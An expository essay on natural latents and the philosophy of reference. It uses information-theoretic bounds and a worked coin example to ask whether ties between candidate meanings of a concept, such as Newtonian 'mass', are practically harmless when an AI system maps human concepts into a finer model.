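# Does the approximate uniqueness of natural latents make ties between concepts harmless?

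## Natural latents and concepts that split

A natural latent is, roughly, a variable that carries exactly the information that several parts of the world have in common. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, used the idea to work out when two minds that describe the world in different terms can translate each other's concepts. Their result bears on an older question about words. People may use a word without trouble for centuries, then learn more about the world and find two precise things where they had seen one. We then need to find what determines which of the two the word means, or show that the choice does not matter.

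Newton's mechanics has one quantity called "mass", while relativity has two. Proper mass stays the same at any speed, and relativistic mass grows with speed. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, about 30 kilometres a second, the two differ by about five parts in a billion, far too little to detect in Newton's day. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 2.3 times the proper mass. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hartry Field concluded in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) that no fact determines which quantity the Newtonians' word referred to, and that it "partially" referred to both.

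An ontology is the set of variables and kinds in which a model describes the world, and relativity has a finer one than Newton's mechanics. A candidate is a precise variable or predicate in the finer ontology that the old word could mean. Two candidates tie when they fit the word's past use equally well and are equally, or almost equally, natural, in a sense that needs some explaining. A contested case is one that tied candidates classify differently. For example, whether a proton's mass changes when it speeds up is a contested case, because its relativistic mass changes but its proper mass does not.

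### Why past use does not decide

The best-known argument that use underdetermines meaning comes from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. He imagined a translator among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that it means "rabbit", then tests the guess by pointing at other things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker says yes to each rabbit and no to an owl. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, these answers support "undetached rabbit-part" just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a rabbit's ear. They also support "rabbit time-slice", and more pointing of the same kind will not help. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which of these the speaker means, rather than a fact the translator lacks the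 evidence to find.

Quine's rival translations are unusual in that the speaker's yes-or-no answers never distinguish them. The candidate meanings of "mass" agree on everything in the record but diverge on a new case, the fast proton. The difficulty is easier to see here, because the finite record has no entry for that case and so can't distinguish the candidates.

### Naturalness as a tie-breaker

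One reply is that the world itself narrows the choice. In *Putnam's Paradox*, the philosopher David Lewis (1984) answered Hilary Putnam's argument that one can make almost any consistent theory true of almost any world by choosing suitable referents for its words. Lewis objected that most of the classes one could choose are "miscellaneous, gerrymandered, ill-demarcated", and that only a small elite follow real sameness and difference in nature. Membership of the elite comes in degrees. The silver things rank above the metal things, followed by the green things and then the "grue" things (green if someone examines them before a set date, blue otherwise). Lewis suggested ranking classes by the length of the chain of definitions that leads to them from the fundamental properties of physics. Cats and puddles lie a long way down the chain, and a random heap of objects lies much further. On his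 view, the right interpretation of a language best balances making its speakers' theories true with giving their words natural referents.

Philosophers call this reference magnetism. David Chalmers writes in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality* that where several candidates are equally well qualified on other grounds, "the most natural candidate is the referent". So "gold" names the element rather than a kind that includes both the element and fool's gold. Similarly, "plus" names addition rather than "quaddition", an invented operation that matches addition on familiar sums but differs elsewhere.

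Chalmers doubts the strong form of the doctrine, in which naturalness fixes reference whatever speakers would say on reflection. Taken to the extreme, it could make "Europe" refer to a neat rectangle and make most people's beliefs about Europe's borders false. He prefers a weaker form, in which naturalness helps fix what a word like "electron" refers to because speakers intend the word to pick out something natural. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Against Magnetism* (2013), argues that there is no evidence that Lewis ever held the doctrine. These disputes change little for the problem of ties. Whether the preference for natural referents lies in the world or in speakers' intentions, it can settle which of two candidates a word refers to only if one is more natural than the other.

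When neither is, the word "refers equally to both", on Lewis's account. His example was Field's "mass", and he thought it pointless to deny that such cases occur. He called the result moderate indeterminacy, because the rival interpretations "have much in common", and distinguished it from the radical indeterminacy that Putnam's argument threatened. In a footnote he granted that rabbit-stages and undetached rabbit-parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all, so his account does little to resolve the indeterminacy in Quine's example.

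Lewis did not prove that tied candidates must have much in common. It is hard to see how his own account of naturalness could support such a proof, since two definitions of equal length may pick out classes that barely overlap. Natural latents are relevant here because there is a theorem about them that is roughly the kind Lewis lacked.

### A person and a system with a finer model

Wentworth and Lorell also start from Quine, but from a different thesis, that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have entirely different internal structures. They contrast this with evidence that minds converge in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the possible referents before they heard it. Neural networks seem to contain much structure that people can interpret, and engineers can merge separately trained networks with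 some success. Wentworth and Lorell thought a guarantee of convergence was still missing.

The essay *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives a toy version of the problem. Alice and Bob see the same stream of numbers and are in predictive agreement, which means they assign the same probabilities to the observations. Alice explains the numbers as rolls of one biased die. Bob uses a large neural network with messy internals, and nothing in it is labeled "bias". Much of interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, involves the same task of matching something in the network to something in a person's picture of the world.

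The essay connects this with the Pointers Problem. People cared about friends and trees long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. The things they value are variables in their own models of the world. To act on those values, an AI system has to find in its own model whatever the person's word stands for.

If the system's model is finer than the person's, perhaps because it has learned from measurements that no person could take in, it may have two variables where the person has one, each of which fits everything the person has ever said. Asking the person may not help, because their model lacks the distinction and they may never have had to draw it before. A physicist who knows relativity would face the same problem in carrying out an instruction that a Newtonian wrote about mass.

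### Mediation and redundancy

A latent, written Λ, is a variable that a model uses to explain observations. Mathematically, it is defined entirely by its probability distribution given the observed variables, or observables, written X1, X2 and so on. The observables might be the readings of two instruments or the states of two regions of space.

Λ satisfies mediation when the observables are independent of each other once Λ is known. For two observables:

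P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ)

Whatever X1 could have told an observer about X2, Λ has told already. Λ satisfies redundancy when each observable alone determines it, so that there are functions f1 and f2 with

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

A natural latent satisfies both.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, divided into chunks that are small compared with the container but still hold a vast number of molecules. X1 is the position and velocity of every molecule in one chunk, and X2 is the same for a chunk some distance away. The temperature is the same throughout and can be calculated very precisely from either chunk, so it is redundant. Chaotic collisions destroy almost all other information that one chunk might carry about the other. Given the temperature, their detailed states are therefore very nearly independent, which means that temperature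 mediates between them.

Their other example is a die rolled 1,000 times, whose bias (the chances of its six faces) is unknown. An observer who does not know the bias can learn something about later rolls from earlier ones, since a surplus of sixes suggests more sixes to come. Once the observer knows the bias, the earlier rolls add nothing, so the bias mediates exactly. The redundancy condition fails if each roll is a separate observable, because a single roll gives hardly any information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell therefore take the first 500 rolls as X1 and the second 500 as X2. In a block of 500, the frequency of a face with a chance of one in six is typically within 1.7 percentage points of the true chance. The two blocks thus give nearly the same estimate, and the bias, stated to a sensible precision, is approximately a natural latent over them.

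The die also shows why neither condition is enough alone. The complete list of the first 500 results mediates between the blocks because it is X1, but it includes the order in which the faces came up, which no one could recover from the second block. We can recover the combined rate of ones and twos from either block, but it doesn't mediate between them, because the blocks also share information about how often the other faces come up. The bias meets both conditions because it contains all the information the blocks share and nothing specific to one block.

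### Errors in bits

Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately. Two quantities from information theory, both in bits, measure how far they fall short.

Entropy measures uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a fair die has about 2.6 bits. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has only 0.08 bits, because the result is hardly ever in doubt. In general one multiplies the probability of each outcome by its logarithm to base 2, adds up the products and reverses the sign:

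H(A) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

Conditional entropy, H(A|B), is the average uncertainty left about A once B is known. It is zero exactly when B determines A. If a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and its indicator light is wrong one time in 100, seeing the light reduces the uncertainty about the switch from 1 bit to about 0.08 bits. By this measure, a latent Λ is redundant to within ε bits if H(Λ|Xi) ≤ ε for every observable Xi.

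KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each observation when someone relies on Q but P is the true distribution. Someone who treats a coin as fair when it lands heads nine times in ten needs 0.53 extra bits per toss. In the reverse case, where the coin is fair but is treated as landing heads nine times in ten, the figure is 0.74 bits. Because the divergence depends on which distribution is the true one, it is not a distance in the everyday sense, but it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

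For mediation, P is the actual joint distribution of the latent and the observables, and Q is the distribution P(Λ) × P(X1|Λ) × P(X2|Λ), in which the observables are exactly independent given the latent. With two observables, the divergence equals the information that X1 and X2 still share once Λ is known. Wentworth and Lorell also express the redundancy error as a KL divergence, which reduces to the conditional entropy above. Because both errors are KL divergences, a proof can add them.

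### From near-uniqueness to harmless ties

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any two natural latents over the same observables are approximately isomorphic, meaning that each has low conditional entropy given the other, within a bound that depends on the approximation errors. They conclude that an agent who uses a natural latent can count on finding it in another agent's model if the two agents agree in their predictions and the other agent's latents also account for what the observables share. This conclusion is about translation between agents, and extending it to ties between concepts is a reconstruction that combines their theorem with the situation Lewis described. The reconstruction also substitutes one kind of naturalness, a pair of conditions on a probability distribution, for another, a short definition in terms of physics.

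The argument that ties are harmless concerns a human concept with two tied candidates in a finer model. If what makes the candidates natural is that both are natural latents over the same observables, then each nearly determines the other. If so, they classify almost every case alike, and contested cases are rare. It would then make little practical difference which candidate an AI system adopts, or whether it notices that there were two.

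Even the opening assumption is substantial. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes natural latents as a low-level tool and says that everyday concepts such as cars, trees and rolling will probably turn out to be more complicated structures, built from several latents that are natural over different variables.

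## What the uniqueness theorem proves

Suppose that a concept is simple enough for a single natural latent to capture it. How far apart two candidates for it can be depends on a theorem that Wentworth and Lorell call Mediator Determines Redund, "redund" being their word for a redundant variable. It concerns two latents over the same observables. One of them, M, mediates between X1 and X2, and the other, R, is redundant. The theorem states that M must then determine R. In the approximate case:

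H(R|M) ≤ mediation error of M + 2 × redundancy error of R

If the observables still share 0.01 bits of information once M is known, and each observable leaves 0.02 bits of uncertainty about R, then someone who knows M has at most 0.05 bits of uncertainty about R on average.

An earlier post on the same mathematics, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024), compares M to a pipe between the observables. Anything that X1 and X2 have in common must have passed through the pipe. R is available at both ends, so it must have passed through the pipe, and anyone who can see everything in the pipe can see R.

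In the gas, R might be whether the temperature is above 50°C, and M might be the pressure and temperature together. Wentworth and Lorell point out that M would still determine R if one added an unrelated die roll to it, or replaced it with the complete state of one chunk. A mediator can contain too little information but never too much, and the reverse is true of a redundant variable. One could replace R with a coarser fact about the temperature, but not with the position of a molecule in one chunk, because the other chunk reveals nothing about that position.

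### The proof for two observables

The proof needs one more quantity, the conditional mutual information I(A;B|C). It is the average number of bits by which learning B reduces the uncertainty about A, for someone who already knows C:

I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C)

It is symmetric in A and B and never negative. The mediation error of M is I(X1;X2|M).

First, split the uncertainty about R that remains after learning M into the part that X1 would remove and the part that X1 would leave:

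H(R|M) = I(R;X1|M) + H(R|X1,M)

The second part is small because R is redundant. Learning M in addition to X1 cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about R, so H(R|X1,M) is at most H(R|X1), which is the redundancy error for X1.

The first part is what R reveals about X1 to someone who knows M. Learning R and X2 together must reveal at least as much about X1 as learning R alone:

I(R;X1|M) ≤ I(X2;X1|M) + I(R;X1|X2,M)

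The first term on the right is the mediation error. The last term is what R adds once X2 is known, and R cannot add more than the uncertainty about R itself, which is at most H(R|X2). Putting the pieces together:

H(R|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2)

The factor of two in the theorem comes from the last two terms, one for each observable.

Information theorists already knew the central inequality. *Structural Properties of Entropic Vectors and Stability of the Ingleton Inequality* (2025) lists it in an appendix as "well-known", in a form where every term is conditional on the same additional variable. The theorem follows directly if we let that variable be M and then drop M from the two redundancy terms, which can only increase them.

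Wentworth and Lorell reach the same sum using diagrams. Each diagram uses arrows to represent a claim about how a distribution factors, and a KL divergence measures its error. Their main tool is the Dangly Bit Lemma. If X determines Y to within ε bits, attaching a copy of Y to X in any diagram that contains X increases the diagram's error by at most ε. They start from the mediation diagram, in which arrows run from M to X1 and to X2, then attach one copy of R to X1 and another to X2. Removing X1 and X2 leaves a diagram in which M separates the two copies of R, and its error is H(R|M).

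The algebra is shorter, but the diagrams are easier to extend to cases that involve other variables, such as the rest of the gas between the two chunks. The theorem also covers more than two observables. The proof needs only two, so one can pick the pair that gives the smallest total error.

### Smallest mediator and largest redundant variable

A natural latent N is both a mediator and redundant, so it can play either role in the theorem. Every mediator determines N because N is redundant. N is therefore the smallest mediator, since any other contains all the information in N and perhaps more. As a mediator, N also determines every redundant variable, which makes it the largest redundant variable.

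In the exact case, this means no redundant variable can have more entropy than a mediator. The post *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* compares the redundant variable with the most entropy to the mediator with the least. A natural latent exists when their entropies are equal. Otherwise, a latent with entropy between the two must fail at least one of the conditions, and improving it on one will tend to make it worse on the other.

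The same post gives an argument that the redundant variable with the highest entropy is unique even without mediation. Suppose two redundant variables tie for the highest entropy. The pair, taken as one variable, is also redundant, so it cannot have more entropy than either member. Each member must therefore determine the other. Using this argument in practice would require searching every redundant variable to find the largest, whereas the theorem only requires checking two conditions on a given variable.

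Now let A and B both be natural latents. Each is a mediator and each is redundant, so the theorem applies in both directions:

H(A|B) ≤ mediation error of B + 2 × redundancy error of A

H(B|A) ≤ mediation error of A + 2 × redundancy error of B

If no error exceeds ε, neither latent leaves more than 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other. The argument that ties are harmless relies on this approximate isomorphism.

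The bound depends on how small the errors are, not on whether they are equal. Two yes-or-no candidates with errors of half a bit each are tied in naturalness, but the theorem then allows 1.5 bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no variable never has more than one bit, so the theorem guarantees nothing for this pair. The argument that ties are harmless therefore works only when both candidates are very natural, which a tie doesn't require.

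No proof can lower the bound in general, as a small example that is not in the paper shows. Two independent alarms each go off on one day in 100, and X1 and X2 are their states on a given day. A constant (a variable with only one value) mediates between them exactly, and either alarm trivially determines it, so it is an exact natural latent. A log that records the state of both alarms also mediates exactly. Someone who sees only one alarm has 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the log, so the log is natural to within 0.08 bits. Given the constant, the uncertainty about the log is 0.16 bits. This exactly equals the bound, which is the mediation error of zero plus twice 0.08. Unlike the constant, the log distinguishes the 2% of days on which an alarm goes off from all the others.

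### Guaranteed translation

Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree in their predictions about X1 and X2. Each has a latent that mediates between X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

As shown above, every mediator determines a natural latent. Conversely, a latent that every mediator determines must satisfy the redundancy condition, which requires X1 and X2 each to determine it. To see why, suppose Alice's latent is a function of Bob's whichever mediator he uses. Bob could use X1 itself, because X1 always mediates, as the complete list of the first 500 die rolls did. In the gas, Bob would then track every molecule in the first chunk and have no notion of temperature. For Alice's latent to be a function of his even then, X1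 must determine it. Bob could equally have used X2, so X2 must determine it as well.

When errors are allowed, the two directions match to within a factor of two. If there are at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent given any exact mediator, its redundancy error is at most ε. Conversely, a redundancy error of ε guarantees at most 2ε bits of uncertainty.

The converse requires the assumption that Alice's latent mediates. Without it, she could use a constant, which is a function of anything Bob might have but usually doesn't account for what the observables share.

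If one candidate for a human concept is natural and the other only mediates, the second determines the first but may also draw many distinctions that the first lacks. For example, Alice can recover her latent from Bob's when he tracks every molecule, but his also contains a great deal that hers does not. Each candidate is guaranteed to determine the other only if both are natural.

The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents still have to do "the hard work" of finding out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. They expect many minds to use natural latents, but their argument for this is intuitive and isn't part of the proof. They argue that a system that has to pass predictions through a narrow channel would benefit from the smallest mediator, and that one that has to cope with the loss of any single input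 would benefit from information that every input carries.

### A coin flipped 2,000 times

In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example of the theorem, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X1 is the first batch of flips, X2 is the second, M is the bias, and R is the median of the first batch.

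The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once it is known. The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch usually determines it too, but if heads and tails are almost level, the two medians may differ. Summing over all the possible pairs of head counts, Wentworth and Lorell find that the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The theorem then gives a bound of

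0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

on the uncertainty about the median for someone who knows the bias. Doubling the error is wasteful here, since the first batch contributes none. If one keeps the two redundancy errors separate, as the proof allows, the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The true value is lower still, at about 0.041 bits by a normal approximation.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell check their figure by noting that 1,000 flips determine the bias to within roughly 0.03 either way. Biases within 0.03 of one half make up about 6% of the range, and there the median has nearly a full bit of uncertainty, which gives about 0.06 bits overall. The table shows how quickly the uncertainty falls as the bias moves away from one half, again using the normal approximation.

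| Bias towards heads | Uncertainty about the median, given the bias |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 bit |
| 0.51 | 0.8 bits |
| 0.55 | less than 0.01 bits |
| 0.60 | practically none |

The median is redundant to a good approximation, but it is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate. Knowing that most flips in the first batch were heads does not reveal whether there were 550 heads or 950, and the second batch contains evidence about that. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information and still share about 2.9 bits once the median is known, so its mediation error is large.

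Redundancy alone does not make a variable unique. A second yes-or-no variable, whether at least 70% of the first batch came up heads, has a redundancy error of about 0.05 bits, slightly lower than the median's. But the two variables differ for nearly every coin with a bias between 0.5 and 0.7, which is a fifth of all coins. The theorem does not rule this out, since neither variable mediates. A word such as "hot", which covers part of a continuous range, looks more like the median than like the bias. If so, the uniqueness result applies to the temperature but does not determine where "hot" should begin.

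### The premises

Four things must hold before the theorem can show that two candidates are nearly the same.

- Both candidates are latents over the same observables. The agents may disagree about other parts of the world, and the theorem is silent on how the candidates behave there.
- Both use the same division of those observables into X1 and X2.
- The two models assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables.
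- Each candidate satisfies both mediation and redundancy, with errors small enough for the bound to be useful.

The second premise, that the agents divide the observables in the same way, is easy to overlook. Suppose a kitchen and a cellar have unrelated temperatures and each contain two accurate thermometers. If X1 and X2 each contain one thermometer from each room, the natural latent is the pair of room temperatures. If X1 contains both kitchen thermometers and X2 both cellar thermometers, the observables are independent and the natural latent is a constant. The four readings and the predictions are the same in both cases. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on some division, and usually picture it as a separation in space or time.

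The proof needs exact predictive agreement because it puts M, R and both observables into one joint distribution. Such a distribution always exists if the agents assign the same probabilities to the observables, but if their predictions differ at all, no single distribution fits both models. When the predictions agree, the bound holds however one combines the agents' latents, because each error depends only on one latent and the observables. Wentworth and Lorell prove that their result tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but this doesn't show that it tolerates differences in prediction.

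The fourth premise can fail because no natural latent exists. With only two flips of a coin of unknown bias, as Wentworth and Lorell note, no latent comes close to being natural, for the same reason that single rolls of the die were not enough.

### The sense in which natural latents are unique

Two natural latents can carry the same information under different labels. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit are isomorphic, and so are a yes-or-no variable and its negation. The theorem treats each such pair as one latent. Someone who wants to act on a latent still has to know which of its values corresponds to which value of the other latent. Conditional entropy also doesn't measure how far apart two values are, so a mistake between 20°C and 21°C can count as much as one between 20°C and 90°C.

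Redundancy keeps irrelevant information out of the latent. Wentworth and Lorell originally used a weaker condition, which allowed "stochastic" latents that contain random noise of their own. For 1,000 flips of a coin, the coin's bias would satisfy the weaker condition, and so would the bias combined with the rainfall in Honolulu on a certain day in 2033. Both carry the same information about the flips, but the rainfall can't be inferred from the bias or the flips. The second candidate fails the stricter redundancy condition because no batch of flips determines it.

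Uniqueness also holds only on average, over the distribution that the two models predict, and an average doesn't show where the disagreements fall. Carol's two medians differ about 1.8% of the time across all possible coins, but about half the time for a fair coin. The theorem's bound is in bits, and converting it to a rate of disagreement takes a further step. The average weights each case by the probability the models give it. If both models give some kind of case a one-in-a-million chance, two yes-or-no latents can take opposite values every time it occurs and still leave at most about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about each other.

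## The case that ties are harmless

Wentworth and Lorell come close to saying that ties do not matter. They wrote that more than one variable will usually approximately satisfy the conditions for a natural latent, but that all such variables contain approximately the same information about the observables, so we can "approximately talk as though the natural latent is unique, for many purposes". They added that some of these variables are better approximations than others.

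Their claim concerns information. It does not mention human concepts or how often two natural latents would classify a case differently.

The case for ignoring ties builds on this claim. Suppose a system has checked that its candidate for a human concept has small mediation and redundancy errors. The theorem then limits how far any equally natural rival can differ from it, even one no one has thought of. The system can adopt its candidate and accept a small risk of classifying a case differently from the rival the person would have preferred. To calculate that risk, we need to convert the theorem's bound from bits into a rate of disagreement.

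### From bits to a rate of disagreement

Call the two candidates C1 and C2. Suppose someone knows the value of C1 in a particular case and has to guess the value of C2. The best strategy is to name whichever value of C2 is most likely given C1. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, proved that the chance of a wrong guess is at most half the conditional entropy:

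P(wrong guess of C2 from C1) ≤ H(C2|C1) / 2

When guessing C2 from C1, the lowest possible error rate is at most half the remaining uncertainty about C2, measured in bits. If C1 leaves 0.02 bits of uncertainty, the best guess is wrong at most 1% of the time. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi had already proved a weaker bound, without the factor of one half. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) also credits the stronger bound to Baladová and to Chu and Chueh.

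The reason is easiest to see for a yes-or-no variable. If the less likely value has probability p, the best guess is wrong with probability p, which is at most one half. As p goes from 0 to one half, the entropy rises from 0 bits to 1 bit along a curve that bulges upwards. The straight line between the same two points has height 2p and lies below the curve, so 2p never exceeds the entropy. At p = 0.1, 2p is 0.2 and the entropy is 0.47 bits. p may vary with the value of C1, but the inequality holds for each value and therefore on average.

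When C2 has more than two values, Hellman and Raviv break the guess into steps. They merge the most likely value with one other, guess whether the true value is in the merged pair, and then guess which of the two it is. If we weight each step by the chance of reaching it, the entropies of the steps add up to the total entropy, and their chances of error add up to the total chance of error. The chance of error at each step is at most half the entropy of that step, so the total chance of error is at most half the total entropy.

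The bound is useless when there are many possible values and a lot of uncertainty, as *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound* points out. With 16 equally likely values, the entropy is 4 bits, so the bound on the chance of error is 200%, while the true chance is 94%. This doesn't affect the argument about ties, which relies on conditional entropies far below one bit.

Entropy alone does not determine how often the best guess is wrong. *Relations Between Entropy and Error Probability* (Feder and Merhav, 1994) gives the full range of error rates possible at each value of the entropy. Suppose C1 determines C2 in 98% of cases and leaves two equally likely values in the other 2%. The conditional entropy is then 0.02 bits, and the best guess is wrong in 1% of cases, which is the maximum for that entropy. If C2 instead had two possible values and the same 0.02 bits of uncertainty in every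 case, the best guess would be wrong only about 0.19% of the time.

The lower end of this range comes from Fano's inequality, a better-known result that relates the same two quantities. Write p for the probability of a wrong guess, M for the number of values C2 can take, and h(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p. Then

H(C2|C1) ≤ h(p) + p log₂(M − 1)

The proof in *Quantum information theory* also splits the uncertainty into two steps. Finding out whether the guess is wrong resolves at most h(p) bits. If it is wrong, M − 1 values remain, and choosing among them takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. So if the conditional entropy is large, p must be large. For a yes-or-no variable, log₂(M − 1) is zero, and half a bit of uncertainty means that at least 11% of guesses are wrong.

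Fano's inequality thus gives a minimum rate of disagreement. Someone who wants to show that ties are harmless needs a maximum, which is what the Hellman-Raviv bound provides. Combining it with the uniqueness theorem gives

rate of disagreement ≤ ½ × mediation error of C1 + redundancy error of C2

If no error exceeds ε bits, the candidates disagree in at most a fraction 1.5ε of cases, or 1.5% when ε is 0.01.

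"Disagree" here means that C2 differs from the value we would guess from C1. A mere difference in labels therefore doesn't count as disagreement, since someone who knows that C2 is the negation of C1 will guess "no" whenever C1 is "yes". But a low rate of wrong guesses doesn't show that C1 and C2 draw the same distinction. In the earlier example of two alarms that each go off one day in 100, someone who knows nothing about a particular day can guess that neither went off and be right 98% of the time.

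### A coin with a rare third type

We can calculate every quantity in the following example, which is not from the literature. A mint produces three types of coin. Type A lands heads 10% of the time, type B 90% and type E 50%. One coin in 1,000 is type E, and the rest are equally likely to be A or B.

A person who has flipped and labeled 100 of these coins has about a 90% chance of never having seen an E coin. Suppose this person hasn't seen one and knows only two kinds of coin, "A" and "B". A system with much more data knows about all three types and has to decide what the person's labels mean. Candidate C1 counts E coins as A, and candidate C2 counts them as B. Both fit the person's past use perfectly. They are also exactly equal in naturalness, because swapping heads and tails turns one into the other. Both are variables in the system's own model, so they share a single probability distribution,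 as the theorem requires.

The observables X1 and X2 are two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin. An A coin gives about 100 heads in a batch, an E coin about 500 and a B coin about 900, and these numbers typically vary by 16 or less. Anyone who sees either batch can tell the coin's type with practically no chance of error, so the redundancy error of each candidate is negligible.

The mediation error is not. C1 files 50.05% of coins under A, and about one in 500 of these is really an E. If the first batch has about 500 heads, the second will too, so the batches are not quite independent given C1. They still share the answer to one question, whether the coin is an A or an E. For coins that C1 files under B there is nothing left to share. The mediation error is the average uncertainty about this question:

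0.5005 × h(0.001 / 0.5005) ≈ 0.5005 × 0.0208 ≈ 0.0104 bits

By symmetry, C2 has the same mediation error. Longer batches would not reduce this error, because it arises from each candidate grouping two types of coin together. They would make the redundancy error even smaller, since Hellman and Raviv show that the chance of misidentifying a type falls exponentially with the number of independent observations.

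According to the theorem, someone who knows C1 has at most 0.0104 bits of uncertainty about C2, ignoring the redundancy error. In this example, the actual uncertainty equals that bound. A coin classified as B under C1 is also classified as B under C2. A coin classified as A under C1 is also classified as A under C2 unless it is an E, so the only uncertainty is again whether the coin is an A or an E.

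Halving 0.0104 bits gives a maximum disagreement of 0.52% of coins. The true figure is 0.1%, because the candidates disagree only about E coins. The bound is five times too high because the uncertainty is spread over many coins. Every coin in C1's category A has a 0.2% chance of being an E, and no coin has a chance close to 50%. Fano's inequality gives a minimum disagreement of 0.09%, just below the true figure.

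A system that chose between C1 and C2 at random would therefore classify at least 999 coins in 1,000 as the person intended, whichever concept the person would have chosen after learning about E coins. The case for harmlessness is strongest here, where the tie is exact and hardly any coins are contested.

### Candidates that often disagree

We can also run the argument in reverse. If two candidates disagree in a fraction d of cases, then

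mediation error of C1 + 2 × redundancy error of C2 ≥ 2d

If two candidates disagree in a fifth of cases, the errors in this sum total at least 0.4 bits, so at least one of them is 0.13 bits or more. Two candidates that often disagree therefore cannot both be nearly natural.

In the example, suppose that 20% of coins are type E and that A and B make up 40% each. A third of the coins that C1 classifies as A are now E coins, and C1's mediation error rises to 0.6 × h(1/3), or about 0.55 bits. C1 therefore fails to account for more than a third of the 1.52 bits of information that the two batches share, up from about 1% when one coin in 1,000 was type E.

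The table shows how the quantities change with the share of E coins. The minimum comes from Fano's inequality and the maximum from the Hellman-Raviv bound.

| Share of E coins | Mediation error of each candidate | Minimum disagreement | True disagreement | Maximum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0104 bits | 0.09% | 0.1% | 0.52% |
| 1% | 0.071 bits | 0.85% | 1% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 0.24 bits | 3.9% | 5% | 12% |
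| 20% | 0.55 bits | 13% | 20% | 28% |

C1 and C2 tie exactly in every row. But as E coins become more common, both become less natural, and a latent with a separate value for E has a growing advantage over them.

This result fills the gap in Lewis's account of moderate indeterminacy, since two candidates with small mediation and redundancy errors must agree on most cases. If two candidates often disagree, that alone shows that at least one of them is defective, meaning that it either omits information that the observables share or includes information that one of the observables lacks.

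### The problem of the many

Philosophers have discussed a similar question about objects. A cloud is a swarm of water droplets that thins out gradually at the edges, so many slightly different collections of droplets have an equal claim to be the cloud. There seem to be either many clouds or none, a puzzle Peter Unger called the problem of the many. *Many, but almost one* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1993) takes up a version due to Peter Geach. Tibbles the cat is shedding on a mat, and 1,000 of her hairs are so loose that it is unclear whether they are still part of her. One candidate for the cat includes all the loose hairs, and 1,000 others each leave out a different hair, so there seem to be 1,001 cats on the mat.

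Naturalness does not break this tie. Lewis says "no handy joint in nature" singles out one of the cats. He also thinks it would be "useless folly" for speakers to settle the matter by decision.

One of his solutions uses a method that Bas van Fraassen devised. A statement is "super-true" if it is true under every way of making the decision that speakers have left unmade. "There is one cat on the mat" is super-true because every way of making the decision picks out exactly one candidate. Someone who says that a famous architect designed Fred's house may never have considered whether "house" includes the attached garage, but the statement is true either way. Lewis observes that "very often our unmade semantic decisions don't matter". In the coin example, "this coin is an A" is true under both candidates if the coin is an A and false under both if it is a B. The choice between C1 and C2 affects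 whether the statement is true only if the coin is an E.

His other solution is closer to the theorem. Lewis treats identity and having no parts in common as opposite ends of a scale. Any two candidates for Tibbles share all but a hair or two, so they are almost identical. Strictly speaking there are many cats, but for most purposes it is "true enough" to say that there is one. Similarly, C1 and C2 are strictly two variables, but each so nearly determines the other that for most purposes we could treat them as one.

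In some ways, this argument suits natural latents better than it suits cats. Lewis knows that his candidates overlap because he describes each one by listing its parts. Nobody can list all the cases that a candidate for a human concept covers, but we can use the theorem to infer that two candidates overlap from facts about each one separately.

The theorem also comes with a measure of closeness, conditional entropy. It gives a definite number for any two variables with a joint distribution, though the number may differ depending on which variable we start from. Hawley's *Almost Identical, Almost Innocent* gives reasons to hesitate over Lewis's scale. She writes that matching the degree of overlap in space to the degree of overlap in parts takes a further assumption, which is easy to miss if we picture two circles sliding together until they coincide.

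Lewis concedes that a chain of things, each almost identical to the next, can link two things that share no part. The same can happen with concepts. For coins like Carol's, we could define "heads-heavy" as landing heads at least 50% of the time, or 51%, and so on up to 70%. Each step reclassifies only 1% of coins, but the first and last definitions classify a fifth of them differently. They can differ this much because none of the definitions mediates. Among natural latents, small steps can't add up like this. If every candidate in a chain has errors of at most ε bits, the theorem applies directly to the first and last, so they differ in at most a fraction 1.5ε of cases, however long the chain is.

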